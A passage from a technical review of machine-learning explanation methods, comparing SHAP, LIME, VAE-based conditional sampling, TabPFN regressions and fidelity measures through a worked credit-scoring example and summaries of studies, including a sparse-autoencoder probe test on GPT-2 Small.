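Olsen and colleagues found the opposite in their 2023 comparison. Their own version of Frye and colleagues' second network did worse than the VAE in all five real-data tests, and worse than even marginal sampling in two of them. Both groups used data on abalone (a sea snail) and on census incomes, but they explained different models and tuned their networks differently, so neither study shows whether generating records or predicting scores is better in general.

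Fitting a separate regression for each subset did better against the VAE, especially when the regression had the same form as the model being explained. For a random forest that rated wines, separate random forests had an error of 0.071, compared with 0.093 for the VAE. For a smooth model that estimated the ages of abalone from eight features, the errors were practically the same, at 1.180 for the VAE and 1.185 for the best separate regression. But the VAE took almost 12 hours and the regressions less than four minutes.

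The order reversed on the census data, which have 14 features and 30,000 training records. The best separate regressions took 35 days of computing time, with an error of 0.026, and the VAE took five and a half days, with an error of 0.027. Another advantage of the VAE is that a lender with several models can use the same generated records to explain all of them, because the VAE learns about applicants and not about any one model.

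### What has changed since 2025

*shapr* now offers the VAE method alongside competing methods, so an analyst can try several without building a network. The competing methods have also improved. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) tested TabPFN, a network that its developers had trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN can make predictions for a new table without further training, so it is practical to run a separate regression for every subset of features.

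Olsen and Christensen reused the datasets and models from the 2023 comparison. The table shows the best result for TabPFN on each.

| Data | Features | VAE | TabPFN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical features | 7 | 1.182 | 1.135 | 1.169 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 1.180 | 1.142 | 1.185 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
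| Census income | 14 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

TabPFN took about four minutes on the full abalone data, although it ran on a graphics processor and the VAE did not. There is now little reason to prefer the VAE for smooth models with few features, but this does not apply to models built from decision trees. Olsen and Christensen say in their abstract that TabPFN is only marginally worse than the best method where it does not win, but its error on the wine data (0.129) is closer to that of marginal sampling (0.145) than to the best result. They also tested no dataset with more than 14 features, so they did not compare the VAE with other methods in the high-dimensional settings where training it on selected subsets helped most.

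Papillon and colleagues compared the VAE with flow matching, a newer generative model, on simulated movement sequences. They treated each time window as one feature and scored each explanation by one minus its correlation with the true values, so lower is better. On the three datasets without a repeating rhythm, the VAE scored between 0.10 and 0.16 and flow matching between 0.29 and 0.41. The VAE also beat samples from the exact distribution, which scored about 0.20. This may be because Papillon and colleagues averaged only five samples at a time, which would favor a VAE whose samples vary too little. They also ran the classifier once on the averaged sequence, whereas conditional SHAP averages the classifier's outputs, so their ranking may not carry over to the standard calculation.

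### SHAP values for factors

Frye and colleagues found that conditional SHAP maps of handwritten digits show the pen strokes more clearly than marginal ones do, but the conditional maps still give one number per pixel. In *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) instead compute SHAP values for a small number of meaningful factors. These factors can come from a learned representation, such as a VAE's, or be quantities the user chooses.

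If a decoder g turns factors z into an input, the analyst can treat f(g(z)) as the model and the factors as its features. This is close to what Chen and colleagues suggested for correlated features. Suppose again that 45% of applicants have both problems, 45% have neither, and 5% have each problem alone. Two independent factors can generate exactly these applicants:

- Distress is high for half of all applicants and determines whether they have high debt.
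- Mismatch is present for one applicant in ten and means that late payments do not follow the debt: either debt without late payments or late payments without debt.

The applicant with both problems has high distress and no mismatch. The expected score is 57 given only the high distress, and 35 (the average of 10 and 60) given only the absence of a mismatch. The overall average is 34, so the SHAP values are +24 for distress and +2 for the absence of a mismatch. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values here because the factors are independent.

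The data would fit equally well if distress determined late payments and a mismatch changed the debt. The table compares the two choices for the risk score and the model that ignores late payments.

| What distress determines | Risk score: distress | Risk score: no mismatch | 10 + 20D: distress | 10 + 20D: no mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 24 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Late payments | 23.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 1 |

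The numbers barely differ, which is reassuring, but the user can't see in either case that the second model ignores late payments, because the distress factor changes both features at once, as it does in a traversal. SHAP divides a score between factors and can't separate features that the encoder has merged into one factor.

This approach needs a decoder because the model can score only complete inputs, but often no decoder is available. For example, a program may detect whether a person in a photo is smiling but be unable to produce the same photo with a different expression. Malach and colleagues (2025) designed *Latent SHAP* for such cases, and it does not require an invertible mapping between inputs and factors.

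Without a decoder, the model's output for a changed set of factors has to be estimated another way, for example by averaging its outputs for real inputs with similar factor values. This works only if the factors retain the information the model uses. Suppose an encoder gives the same middle value of distress to every applicant with a single problem, but the model gives half of them a score of 30 and the other half a score of 20. The estimate for all of them is then 25, and SHAP values computed from it would explain a score that none of them received.

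### A separate set of weights for each applicant

A learned encoding can also produce linear weights. Piaggesi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, propose a method called ILLUME, which combines one surrogate for all inputs with a linear transformation that an encoder chooses for each input. The encoder does not have to be a VAE. If it gives input x the transformation W(x), and the surrogate is a linear model with weights b, the prediction is

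c + b · W(x)x

For each applicant, this gives a list of weights on the original features, W(x)ᵀb, which is the same kind of list that LIME gives the user. A trained encoder can produce the weights immediately, without fitting a new surrogate for every applicant as LIME does.

Weights that vary between applicants can represent the interaction that a single linear surrogate misses. The risk score can be written as

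10 + (20 + 10L)D + (10 + 10D)L

An applicant with both problems then has weights of 30 for debt and 20 for late payments, and gets the correct score of 60. An applicant with only high debt has weights of 20 and 20, and gets the correct score of 30. The global surrogate, which used weights of 30 and 20 for everyone, was wrong by 5 points in both cases.

But many other sets of weights fit the scores just as exactly. Assigning the whole interaction to debt gives the applicant with both problems weights of 40 and 10, while assigning it to late payments gives 20 and 30. All three versions reproduce every applicant's score, so a perfect fit does not show that the weights are right. Something else in the training has to determine which set is used, such as a requirement that similar applicants get similar weights, and the explanation will depend on which set that is.

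Paying off the debt would lower the score by 40 points, from 60 to 20, even though the debt has a weight of 30. The other 10 points come from the weight on late payments, which would also fall, from 20 to 10. A user who knows how to read an ordinary linear model would wrongly expect a drop of 30 points.

### Errors that the user cannot see

All three combinations rely on a learned network to explain the model, and the network's errors can look like facts about the model. Suppose a VAE used for conditional SHAP generates late payments for 80% of high-debt applicants when the true figure is 90%. Then v(D) falls from 57 to 54. For the applicant with both problems, the SHAP value for debt falls from 13.5 to 12 and the value for the late payment rises from 12.5 to 14, so the late payment now appears to be the main reason for the high score. Checking the sum doesn't detect the error, because the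 values still add up to 26, as they would with any estimate of v(D).

Such mistakes can be common. Olsen and colleagues note that their VAE can generate negative values for features that are always positive, because it models numerical features with normal distributions. Errors were much larger on Papillon and colleagues' two datasets with a repeating walking rhythm. For time windows, the VAE's explanations had error scores of 0.76 and 0.87, compared with 0.22 on both datasets when the samples came from the exact distribution. Papillon and colleagues consider time windows a poor choice for such data, since each window repeats the others, but the gap suggests that the VAE's samples also contributed to the errors.

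On real data, even the analyst may not notice. The measure that Frye and colleagues used can rank estimators, but it can't show how far the best one is from the truth unless the measure's minimum is known. The ranking can also be wrong. In Olsen and colleagues' simulation with 10 features and 1,000 records, assuming a normal distribution scored slightly better than the VAE on this measure but gave SHAP values that were a third less accurate.

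The analyst can partly check the network by hiding known values and seeing how well it restores them, as Papillon and colleagues recommend before relying on a generative model. The lender can hide the late payments of real high-debt applicants and compare the share generated with late payments to the true 90%. For SHAP values on factors, the analyst can compare the scores of real and reconstructed applicants, as with a traversal.

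## Which explanation best reproduces the model's predictions?

On 13 real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer reproduced models' predictions more accurately from SHAP values than from LIME's weights, though most of the gap came from the scale of LIME's weights. A linear model's own weights reproduce its predictions exactly. Researchers have rarely scored VAEs on this measure.

### Measuring the fit

A common measure of how well the linear surrogate, 5 + 30D + 20L, fits the lender's risk score is

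R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the model's predictions)

The surrogate misses the model's score by 5 points for all four kinds of applicant, so its mean squared error is 25. The model's scores of 10, 20, 30 and 60 differ from their average of 30 by 20, 10, 0 and 30 points, so their variance is (400 + 100 + 0 + 900) / 4 = 350. R² is therefore 1 − 25/350, or about 0.93. R² is 1 for a perfect copy of the model, 0 for predicting the average for everyone, and negative for anything worse than that.

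R² is useless for evaluating SHAP values on the applicants they explain. The values add up to each applicant's score by construction, so R² is always 1. It would still be 1 if the software split an applicant's 30 extra points at random, for instance 3 for debt and 27 for the late payment. A meaningful test has to use something the method does not guarantee, such as predictions for other applicants.

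### Rebuilding predictions for new cases

Selbæk and Hammer turn SHAP values into a predictor as follows:

1. Compute SHAP values for a sample of training cases.
2. For each feature, sort these cases by the feature's value into 20 groups and average its SHAP values within each group. This gives a curve that shows the typical attribution for each value.
3. For a new case, read off each feature's curve and add the readings to the average prediction.
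4. Compare the results with the model's predictions on held-out data.

The same steps apply to LIME after its slopes are converted to contributions. The comparison also includes two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve shows the model's average prediction when the analyst gives every case the same value on one feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in prediction over many small steps in a feature.

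In the lender's example with independent features, high debt has a SHAP value of 17.5 for an applicant with a late payment and 12.5 for one without, an average of 15. The SHAP values for a late payment average 10. The rebuilt score for the applicant with both problems is therefore 30 + 15 + 10 = 55. All four rebuilt scores match the linear surrogate's, so R² is again 0.93. Averaging removes SHAP's built-in advantage of fitting each explained applicant exactly, but it also discards the information the individual values gave about the interaction.

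Selbæk and Hammer explained the predictions of random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and split each dataset into training and test data 20 times. The table shows the averages for the real datasets. AUC, used for the classification tasks, is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

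| Source of the predictions | R² against the model | R² after rescaling | AUC against the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |
| Averages of the model's own predictions | – | 0.781 | – |
| Linear model fitted to the outcome | – | – | 0.883 |
| Additive curves fitted to the outcome | – | – | 0.900 |
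| The models being explained | – | – | 0.917 |

For the middle column, Selbæk and Hammer multiplied each feature's curve by a coefficient chosen to fit the model's predictions. This hardly changed SHAP's result but raised LIME's by more than 0.2, which cut SHAP's lead from 0.258 to 0.061. They attribute the difference to LIME's penalty, which shrinks its weights. If a penalty halved both weights in the lender's surrogate, R² would fall from 0.93 to 0.70, although high debt would still count for one and a half times as much as a late payment. Doubling the weights would restore R² to 0.93. This kind of shrinking doesn't mislead a user who only wants to know which feature matters more, but it does mislead one who wants to know how many points a feature is worth.

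Even after rescaling, LIME did slightly worse than a control that used no explanation. For the control, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's own predictions within each group of feature values. They write that it lost to every explanation method, but its R² of 0.781 is higher than LIME's 0.762. They also predicted each new case directly from the LIME models fitted to nearby cases, which scored only 0.463. They ran LIME with 1,000 perturbed copies per explanation and explained 300 cases per dataset split, so larger samples might improve both LIME results.

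### Why SHAP came first

SHAP's lead over partial dependence comes from features that vary together. When features are independent, Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model, so SHAP can beat it only by chance. In their five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scored lower every time, by 0.005 on average. It scored higher on 12 of the 13 real datasets.

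A partial dependence curve for debt averages the model's output over combinations of debt and late payments that may rarely occur. The SHAP curve averages attributions only over real cases with a given level of debt, so it can reflect what usually accompanies that level. For the tree models, marginal SHAP and TreeSHAP's alternative version gave practically the same results (0.814 and 0.813 for gradient boosting after rescaling).

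Selbæk and Hammer excluded one other dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one support vector machine that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. The table therefore probably understates SHAP's lead over partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer did not test whether the results depend on using 20 groups.

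The last column of the table matters for choosing between SHAP and linear weights, because it shows that a plain linear model predicts the true outcome better than a person could using LIME's explanation of a complex model, and almost as well as a person could using SHAP's. Selbæk and Hammer think the results favour a complex model with explanations, because this keeps the higher accuracy of 0.917 and the explanations lose little.

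The additive curves fitted directly to the outcome reach an AUC of 0.900, which is 0.017 lower than the complex model's. They describe their own model completely, so a lender using them could show each applicant exactly how the score arose. The complex model's extra accuracy comes from interactions that none of these additive summaries can show. Which model is better depends on how much the lender would lose by ranking applicants slightly less well, which R² doesn't measure.

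The test also doesn't measure how hard an explanation is to use. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless to a practitioner, so separate evidence is needed on whether fidelity scores predict usefulness to people.

### Can a fidelity measure recognise a bad explanation?

Selbæk and Hammer tested their measure and five established ones on damaged explanations. They either added random noise to each feature's curve or shuffled the curve's values, which matched attributions of the right size to the wrong feature values. A sound measure should give the original explanation a better score than the damaged one.

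Their R² did so in 97% of comparisons. Faithfulness correlation, which measures whether replacing features with large attributions changes the output most, did so in 98%. The difference is too small to show that either measure is better.

Infidelity, which compares the attributions with the effect of small changes to the input, was correct in 74% of cases overall but only 35% of those with shuffled curves, where it usually scored the shuffled explanation as better. Complexity and sparseness, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, were correct in about a third of cases. Noise tends to inflate a few attributions at random, which makes an explanation look more concentrated. So if one method produces sparser explanations than another, that is no evidence that it is more faithful.

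The damage was to curves, which favors a measure built on curves. Selbæk and Hammer concede that a different kind of damage might rank the measures differently. But a measure that scores shuffled attributions above the original ones is clearly not measuring fidelity.

### Fidelity near one case

LIME's own fidelity score, the R² of its surrogate on the perturbed copies, depends on the kernel width. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) reports a case where the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the model's output. With a width of 0.1, all of LIME's weights were zero.

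A surrogate can also fit a wide area better than the area it is supposed to explain. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured LIME's fidelity within circles of different sizes on a dataset shaped like two half-moons. Fidelity was significantly worse in small circles than in large ones because distant points had influenced the surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports lower local error from a nonlinear surrogate, with less variation between cases. However, a user who switches to such a surrogate no longer gets one slope per feature.

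Amparore and colleagues show that the choice of test can reverse the ranking of LIME and SHAP. Their toolkit, LEAF, turns SHAP values into slopes by dividing each one by the feature's distance from its average. For the lender's applicant with both problems, this gives 17.5 / 0.5 = 35 for debt and 12.5 / 0.5 = 25 for the late payment. The resulting model, 35D + 25L, gives this applicant the correct score of 60, and the linear surrogate does not. But over all four kinds of applicant, the SHAP-based model's R² is 0.89, compared with 0.93 for the surrogate.

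LEAF produced a similar conflict with a random forest that predicted from ten features whether a person often consumed caffeine. The explanations could show only four features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement with the forest was:

| Where LEAF measured agreement | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| On perturbed copies of the person's record | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| On the person's own record | 0.78 | 0.949 |

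Amparore and colleagues warn that the test on perturbed copies favours LIME, which fits its surrogate to copies of the same kind. The test on the person's own record favours SHAP for a similar reason. SHAP does not reach 1 because the values of the four features shown and the average add up to 0.67, while the forest's prediction was 0.72. A user who sees a shortened list of SHAP values therefore loses the exact sum, which is one of the main reasons to use SHAP.

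Neither LIME's nor SHAP's own check reliably reveals that an explanation has changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* kept a random forest fixed and rounded each person's age to the midpoint of a range. LIME's weights changed in some conditions, but the R² of its surrogate stayed practically constant. The equivalent check for SHAP is whether the values add up to the prediction. It would not reveal a change either, because KernelSHAP forces them to add up.

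### Removing or revealing features

If an explanation ranks features correctly, replacing the highest-ranked ones should change the prediction most. In the lender's example, removing the high debt lowers the applicant's score more than removing the late payment does. SHAP, LIME and the linear surrogate all rank debt first, so they would all pass. A test of this kind scores only the order of the features, not the numbers the user sees. (Researchers can also intervene on features inside a network, which raises separate problems.)

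Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, used such a test on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. Their score is

1 − |change in prediction| / |original prediction|

Ralinirina and colleagues say that a fidelity score near 1 means the removed features matter, but under their formula a score of 1 means that the prediction didn't change at all. Replacing the three features that LIME ranked highest for a neural network gave a score of 0.984, an average change in the prediction of only 1.6%. Replacing SHAP's top three gave 0.839, a change of 16%, so SHAP did better on fidelity. The researchers nevertheless conclude that LIME found the important features, and LIME gets a higher overall "Trust Score" for this network than SHAP, 0.812 against 0.729.

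Ralinirina and colleagues found that the score for an XGBoost model, a type of gradient-boosted tree model, was about 0.62 whether they removed 3 features or 82, with either SHAP or LIME. They attribute this to the model being overconfident. The scores could also be the same if the model relied on three features or fewer and both methods had found them. The dataset has only 253 records, and the audit used 30 of them, so it is better evidence about how this kind of test can go wrong than about SHAP and LIME.

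An analyst can also start with no features and reveal them one at a time, highest-ranked first. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, add up the distance between the expected prediction and the model's actual prediction after each step, so a lower total is better. SHAP's order does not always give the lowest total. Suppose a model scores an applicant 2 points above the average. Knowing only their debt would put the expected score 8 points above the average, and knowing only their income would put it 1 point below. The SHAP values are then +5.5 for debt and −3.5 for income, so SHAP reveals debt first. This leaves the expected score 6 points from the actual one, whereas revealing income first would leave it 3 points away.

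Kwon and Zou simulated a linear model with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair. SHAP's ordering of the features had a total error of 1.65. SHAP gives a feature's effect the same weight however many other features are already known. Kwon and Zou's own method, WeightedSHAP, reduced the error to 0.77 by giving the effect more weight at some stages, such as when nearly all the other features are known.

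The comparison is not quite fair, because WeightedSHAP chooses its weights to minimise the error being compared, and it can choose SHAP's equal weights. Results for predicting the true outcome are more persuasive, since the method did not optimise for them. On airfoil data, a model reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with WeightedSHAP's first ten features and never got that low with SHAP's order. On fraud data, a model reached an AUC of 0.995 with WeightedSHAP's first 14 features and never reached that with SHAP's order. However, WeightedSHAP's attributions, unlike SHAP's, do not add up to the prediction.

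### Models with known answers

Another way to test an explanation is to build a model whose correct attributions are known. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) used models that are sums of terms, each depending on one or a few features. The value of each term is its true contribution to the prediction. The study tested 2,000 artificial models and several trained on real data, and measured how far the direction of each explanation differed from that of the true contributions, with 0 meaning no difference.

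| Data | Model | SHAP | Conditional SHAP | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | Additive curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| Boston housing | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Additive curves | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.328 |
| FICO (credit) | Additive curves | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.795 |
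| FICO (credit) | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.761 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

SHAP's near-perfect results follow from the mathematics. In a sum of one-feature terms, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly its term minus the term's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. If terms share features, as in the lender's score, their method compares only the total for the group. Any division of the applicant's 30 points between debt and late payment would pass, so the test can't show whether SHAP divides interactions sensibly. Because SHAP's total is right by construction, its errors on the more complicated artificial models must come from estimating the values.

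Carmichael and Scheirer also score LIME against each feature's contribution to the prediction, whereas LIME estimates a slope. If a feature contributes its own square, then at a value of 3 it contributes 9, but the slope is 6, and multiplying slope by value gives 18. LIME could therefore find the slope perfectly and still score badly. Similarly, Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that conditional SHAP did worse than ordinary SHAP, but conditional SHAP is designed to give credit to correlated features. The large gaps in the table arise mainly because the methods measure different things, and only partly because LIME estimates slopes badly.

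Carmichael and Scheirer ranked explanation methods by how well their contributions added up to the model's output, and again by how close they were to the true contributions. The rank correlation between the two rankings varied from 0.2 to 1, though each ranking had at most five methods. The earlier example of the two credit bureaus shows how the rankings can differ, because very different weights on the two debt figures give almost the same predictions.

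In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each designed to show a particular behaviour. On a network that computes a weighted sum, KernelSHAP and LIME without a penalty both had an error of zero. On a network in which some features cancel the effect of others, KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470, compared with 0.179 for LIME. Another program that estimates Shapley values, by sampling orders of features, had an error of 0.055. Both programs estimate the same values, so KernelSHAP's large error here comes from how it estimates them rather than from the Shapley rule.

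Even for a hand-built network, the correct attributions can depend on the method used to calculate them. Lee and colleagues derived theirs by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero. For the lender's applicant, two different pairs of attributions are correct. Replacing one problem at a time gives 40 and 30 points, while the Shapley values for the same reference applicant are 30 and 20.

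### An essay scorer explained through a surrogate

Fidelity matters even more when the features in the explanation are not the model's own inputs. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained the language model DeBERTa to score school essays, with a separate model for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits, Expression and Conventions. DeBERTa's input is the essay text, so they described each essay by 61 features, such as average sentence length and variety of vocabulary, and tried to reproduce DeBERTa's scores from these.

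| Approach | What it uses | R² across the six models | Essays used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Averages of six groups of features chosen in advance | 0.33–0.57 | Same as for fitting |
| Hierarchical | Averages of three to ten groups of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | Same as for fitting |
| Factor analysis | Up to eight latent factors | 0.43–0.86 | Same as for fitting |
| Random forest | All 61 features | 0.81–0.95 | Held out |

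The first three approaches feed their summaries into a linear regression. Scoring them on the same essays used to fit the regression gives them an advantage. The advantage is small because each regression has at most ten inputs and there were about 12,700 essays per prompt. The random forest did best for all six models, even though its test was harder.

The forest could use all 61 features, while each regression used only a few summaries of them, so this result does not show that linear weights are a poor explanation of DeBERTa. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the forest did better because it handles curves and interactions or because the summaries had lost information. A linear regression on all 61 features would have helped to separate these two possibilities, but they did not include one.

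SHAP values were then computed for the forest, so they add up to the forest's predictions, not DeBERTa's. The R² of 0.81 to 0.95 measures how closely the forest reproduces DeBERTa's scores, leaving 5% to 19% of their variance unexplained. Nobody tested how well a reader could rebuild either model's scores from the SHAP values.

A high R² also doesn't show that DeBERTa uses the features the forest relies on. The most important feature in all six forests was "cohesion strength", which combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with response length. For Conventions, the features that Hemenway and Wolfe had matched to the scoring guide, such as those for grammar, accounted for only 12% to 18% of the top 15 features' total importance. DeBERTa may have scored grammar partly by how well developed an essay was. But the grammar features were crude, so the forest may have used cohesion as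 a substitute for errors that only DeBERTa could detect.

### Putting a VAE on the same scale

Factor analysis is the method in these comparisons most similar to a VAE. Both describe data by a few latent factors, but factor analysis treats each feature as a weighted sum of the factors plus noise, whereas a VAE uses a neural network. Its results ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, which suggests that factors learned without regard to the model's predictions can miss much of what determines those predictions. How much better a VAE would have done is unknown.

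A direct comparison is possible in principle, because Selbæk and Hammer's test works for any explanation that gives a prediction for every input. An analyst could encode held-out applicants with the VAE, read the score for their factor values off a traversal, and calculate R² against the model. But VAE studies usually report other measures, such as how strongly the factors influence the classifier's output for generated images, or how close a counterfactual is to the original input. These measures can't be compared with SHAP's R² of 0.798.

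Some studies that involve an autoencoder report fidelity for a different explanation, such as a local surrogate model. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (2022) builds on ALIME, a version of LIME that uses an autoencoder to improve local fidelity and stability. A better fidelity score would be evidence for the improved surrogate, but it would not measure how well latent traversals reproduce the model's predictions.

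R² alone would also make a VAE look better than it is. Suppose again that 90% of the lender's applicants have either both problems or neither. The formula based on the VAE's distress factor, 34 + 25 × distress, then has a mean squared error of 11.5, and the scores have a variance of 574, so its R² is 0.98. That is almost the same as for the best linear surrogate with separate weights for debt and late payments, even though the formula can't tell the two problems apart. Reporting the error separately for the 10% of applicants with just one problem would reveal this.

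## Do SHAP values or weights better identify the features that drive a language model?

In a test on the language model GPT-2 Small, SHAP values gave some indication of how strongly a feature affects the model's output and linear weights gave some indication of the direction, but neither indicated both. Xie and Al-Moubayed changed features inside the model and measured how the output changed, rather than rebuilding the model's predictions.

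### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of GPT-2 Small represents the text so far with 768 numbers, called activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents the activations with a much larger set of variables, only a few of which are nonzero at once. Its encoder computes these variables, and its decoder approximates the original activations by adding up a fixed pattern for each nonzero variable. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 variables at layer 7 of 12 in GPT-2 Small.

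Results for sparse autoencoders are not evidence about VAEs, because the two designs differ. Both have an encoder and a decoder, but a VAE usually has only a few factors, and its encoder outputs a probability distribution for each. A sparse autoencoder outputs one definite value per variable, with no penalty to keep the values near a normal distribution. The two designs do not combine easily. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, added a VAE's random sampling to a sparse autoencoder for a one-layer language model. The autoencoder then reproduced about a third of the variance in the activations, down from 90%, and two runs on the same token selected sets of variables that overlapped little more than random sets would.

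A linear probe is a linear model that predicts something about a text from a language model's internal state. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained one to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, using the sparse autoencoder's variables at the last token as input features. The probe classified 76% of the sentences correctly. Each feature has a weight in the probe, and SHAP can divide the probe's output among the features.

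### Changing one feature at a time

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested the 116 features that had a nonzero weight and were active in at least 5% of the validation sentences. For each feature, the main test had four steps:

1. Run a sentence through GPT-2 Small up to layer 7 and encode the activations as features.
2. Raise one feature at the last token by an amount scaled to its usual level when active.
3. Decode the result and run the remaining layers.
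4. Measure the change in the model's score for "wonderful" as the next word minus its score for "awful".

They compared this with a run that encoded and decoded the activations without changing anything, so that the sparse autoencoder's errors did not count as an effect of the feature.

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared the features' attributions with their effects separately for size and direction. For size, they ranked the features by the absolute value of their attribution and by the absolute value of their effect, then correlated the two rankings. A feature that raises the score difference by 0.3 therefore has the same effect size as one that lowers it by 0.3. For direction, they kept the signs. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

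| Probe | Score for each feature | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP value | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Non-linear | SHAP value | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Non-linear | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Non-linear | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Non-linear | Overall strength of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

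The non-linear probe is a small neural network with 32 hidden units, so each feature has 32 first-layer weights. The overall strength of those weights has no sign, so it can't predict the direction of a feature's effect.

The result for direction is clearer than the result for size. A correlation based on 116 features has a standard error of about 0.09, so the weights' 0.410 for direction is well above both zero and SHAP's −0.054. For size, SHAP's 0.256 and the weights' 0.096 are close enough that the difference could be chance.

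### Why the averaged SHAP values lost the direction

The SHAP values in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences, with signs kept. In a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value for one sentence is its weight times its distance from the reference average, so the average over sentences is

weight × (average over the 2,000 sentences − average over the reference sentences)

The reference consisted of 100 sentences drawn at random from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages differ only by chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.50 over the 2,000 sentences. If it averages 0.55 over the reference sentences, its averaged SHAP value is −0.10. If it averaged 0.45 over a different 100 sentences, that value would be +0.10. The sign of the averaged value is therefore close to random, even though the SHAP value for each sentence is correct.

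The size of the averaged value is less arbitrary. A feature whose level varies widely tends to show a larger difference by chance, so the averaged value behaves like a noisy version of the standardised weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed also pushed features harder if they were usually more strongly active. This may be why SHAP did better than the raw weights on size, and standardised weights might have done as well.

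So the correlation of −0.054 provides little information about SHAP values for individual predictions, but it does show that signed averages summarise them poorly. An analyst who wants one number per feature could average the absolute SHAP values and take the direction of the feature's effect from its weight.

### Agreement between methods is not fidelity

Integrated gradients and gradient times input have no separate rows for the linear probe because they give the same numbers as SHAP. Gradient times input multiplies the difference between a feature's value and its reference value by the model's slope at the actual input. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path from the reference to the input instead. A linear model's slope for a feature is always that feature's weight, so both methods give the weight times the difference, which is also the SHAP value.

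The three methods therefore agree perfectly on the linear probe, and all three have a correlation of −0.054 with the direction of the effect. Counting them as three independent results would be a mistake. Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests on the linear probe remained significant, but three of the four are the same correlation with the size of the effect under different names.

On the non-linear probe the slope varies, so the methods can differ. Their rankings still correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the measured effects. All three methods explain the same probe from the same reference, so they can all credit a feature that the probe relies on but GPT-2 Small does not use.

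Disagreement between methods also doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested three gradient-based methods on models that plan delivery routes. Deleting the stop that each method rated highest changed the model's decision about equally often for all three, although the methods rated different kinds of information as important. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two methods explain the same output relative to the same reference before treating their differences as real disagreement.

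### One sentence at a time

Averaging SHAP values may hide information about individual sentences, so Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a second test on 100 of them. For each sentence, they took the 20 features with the largest SHAP values for that sentence and the 20 with the largest averaged values. They then set each feature to zero and recorded the effect.

When inactive features were included, the SHAP values for the sentence predicted the size of the effect far better than the averaged values did, mostly because they showed which features were active. With the linear probe, their average correlation was 0.414, against −0.269 for the averaged values. Many of the features that rank highly on average are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. The next table leaves out the inactive features.

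| Probe | What the values predict | SHAP values for the sentence | Averaged SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Non-linear | Size | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Non-linear | Direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

The advantage on size disappears, and with the non-linear probe it reverses. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that SHAP values for single sentences carry information about direction that averaging destroys. They are probably right, but most of the gap comes from the strongly negative correlations of the averaged values, not from good results for single sentences. They also used the same averaged values for all 100 sentences, so one unlucky reference sample could have lowered the correlation in every sentence.

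### Inserted and deleted sentiment

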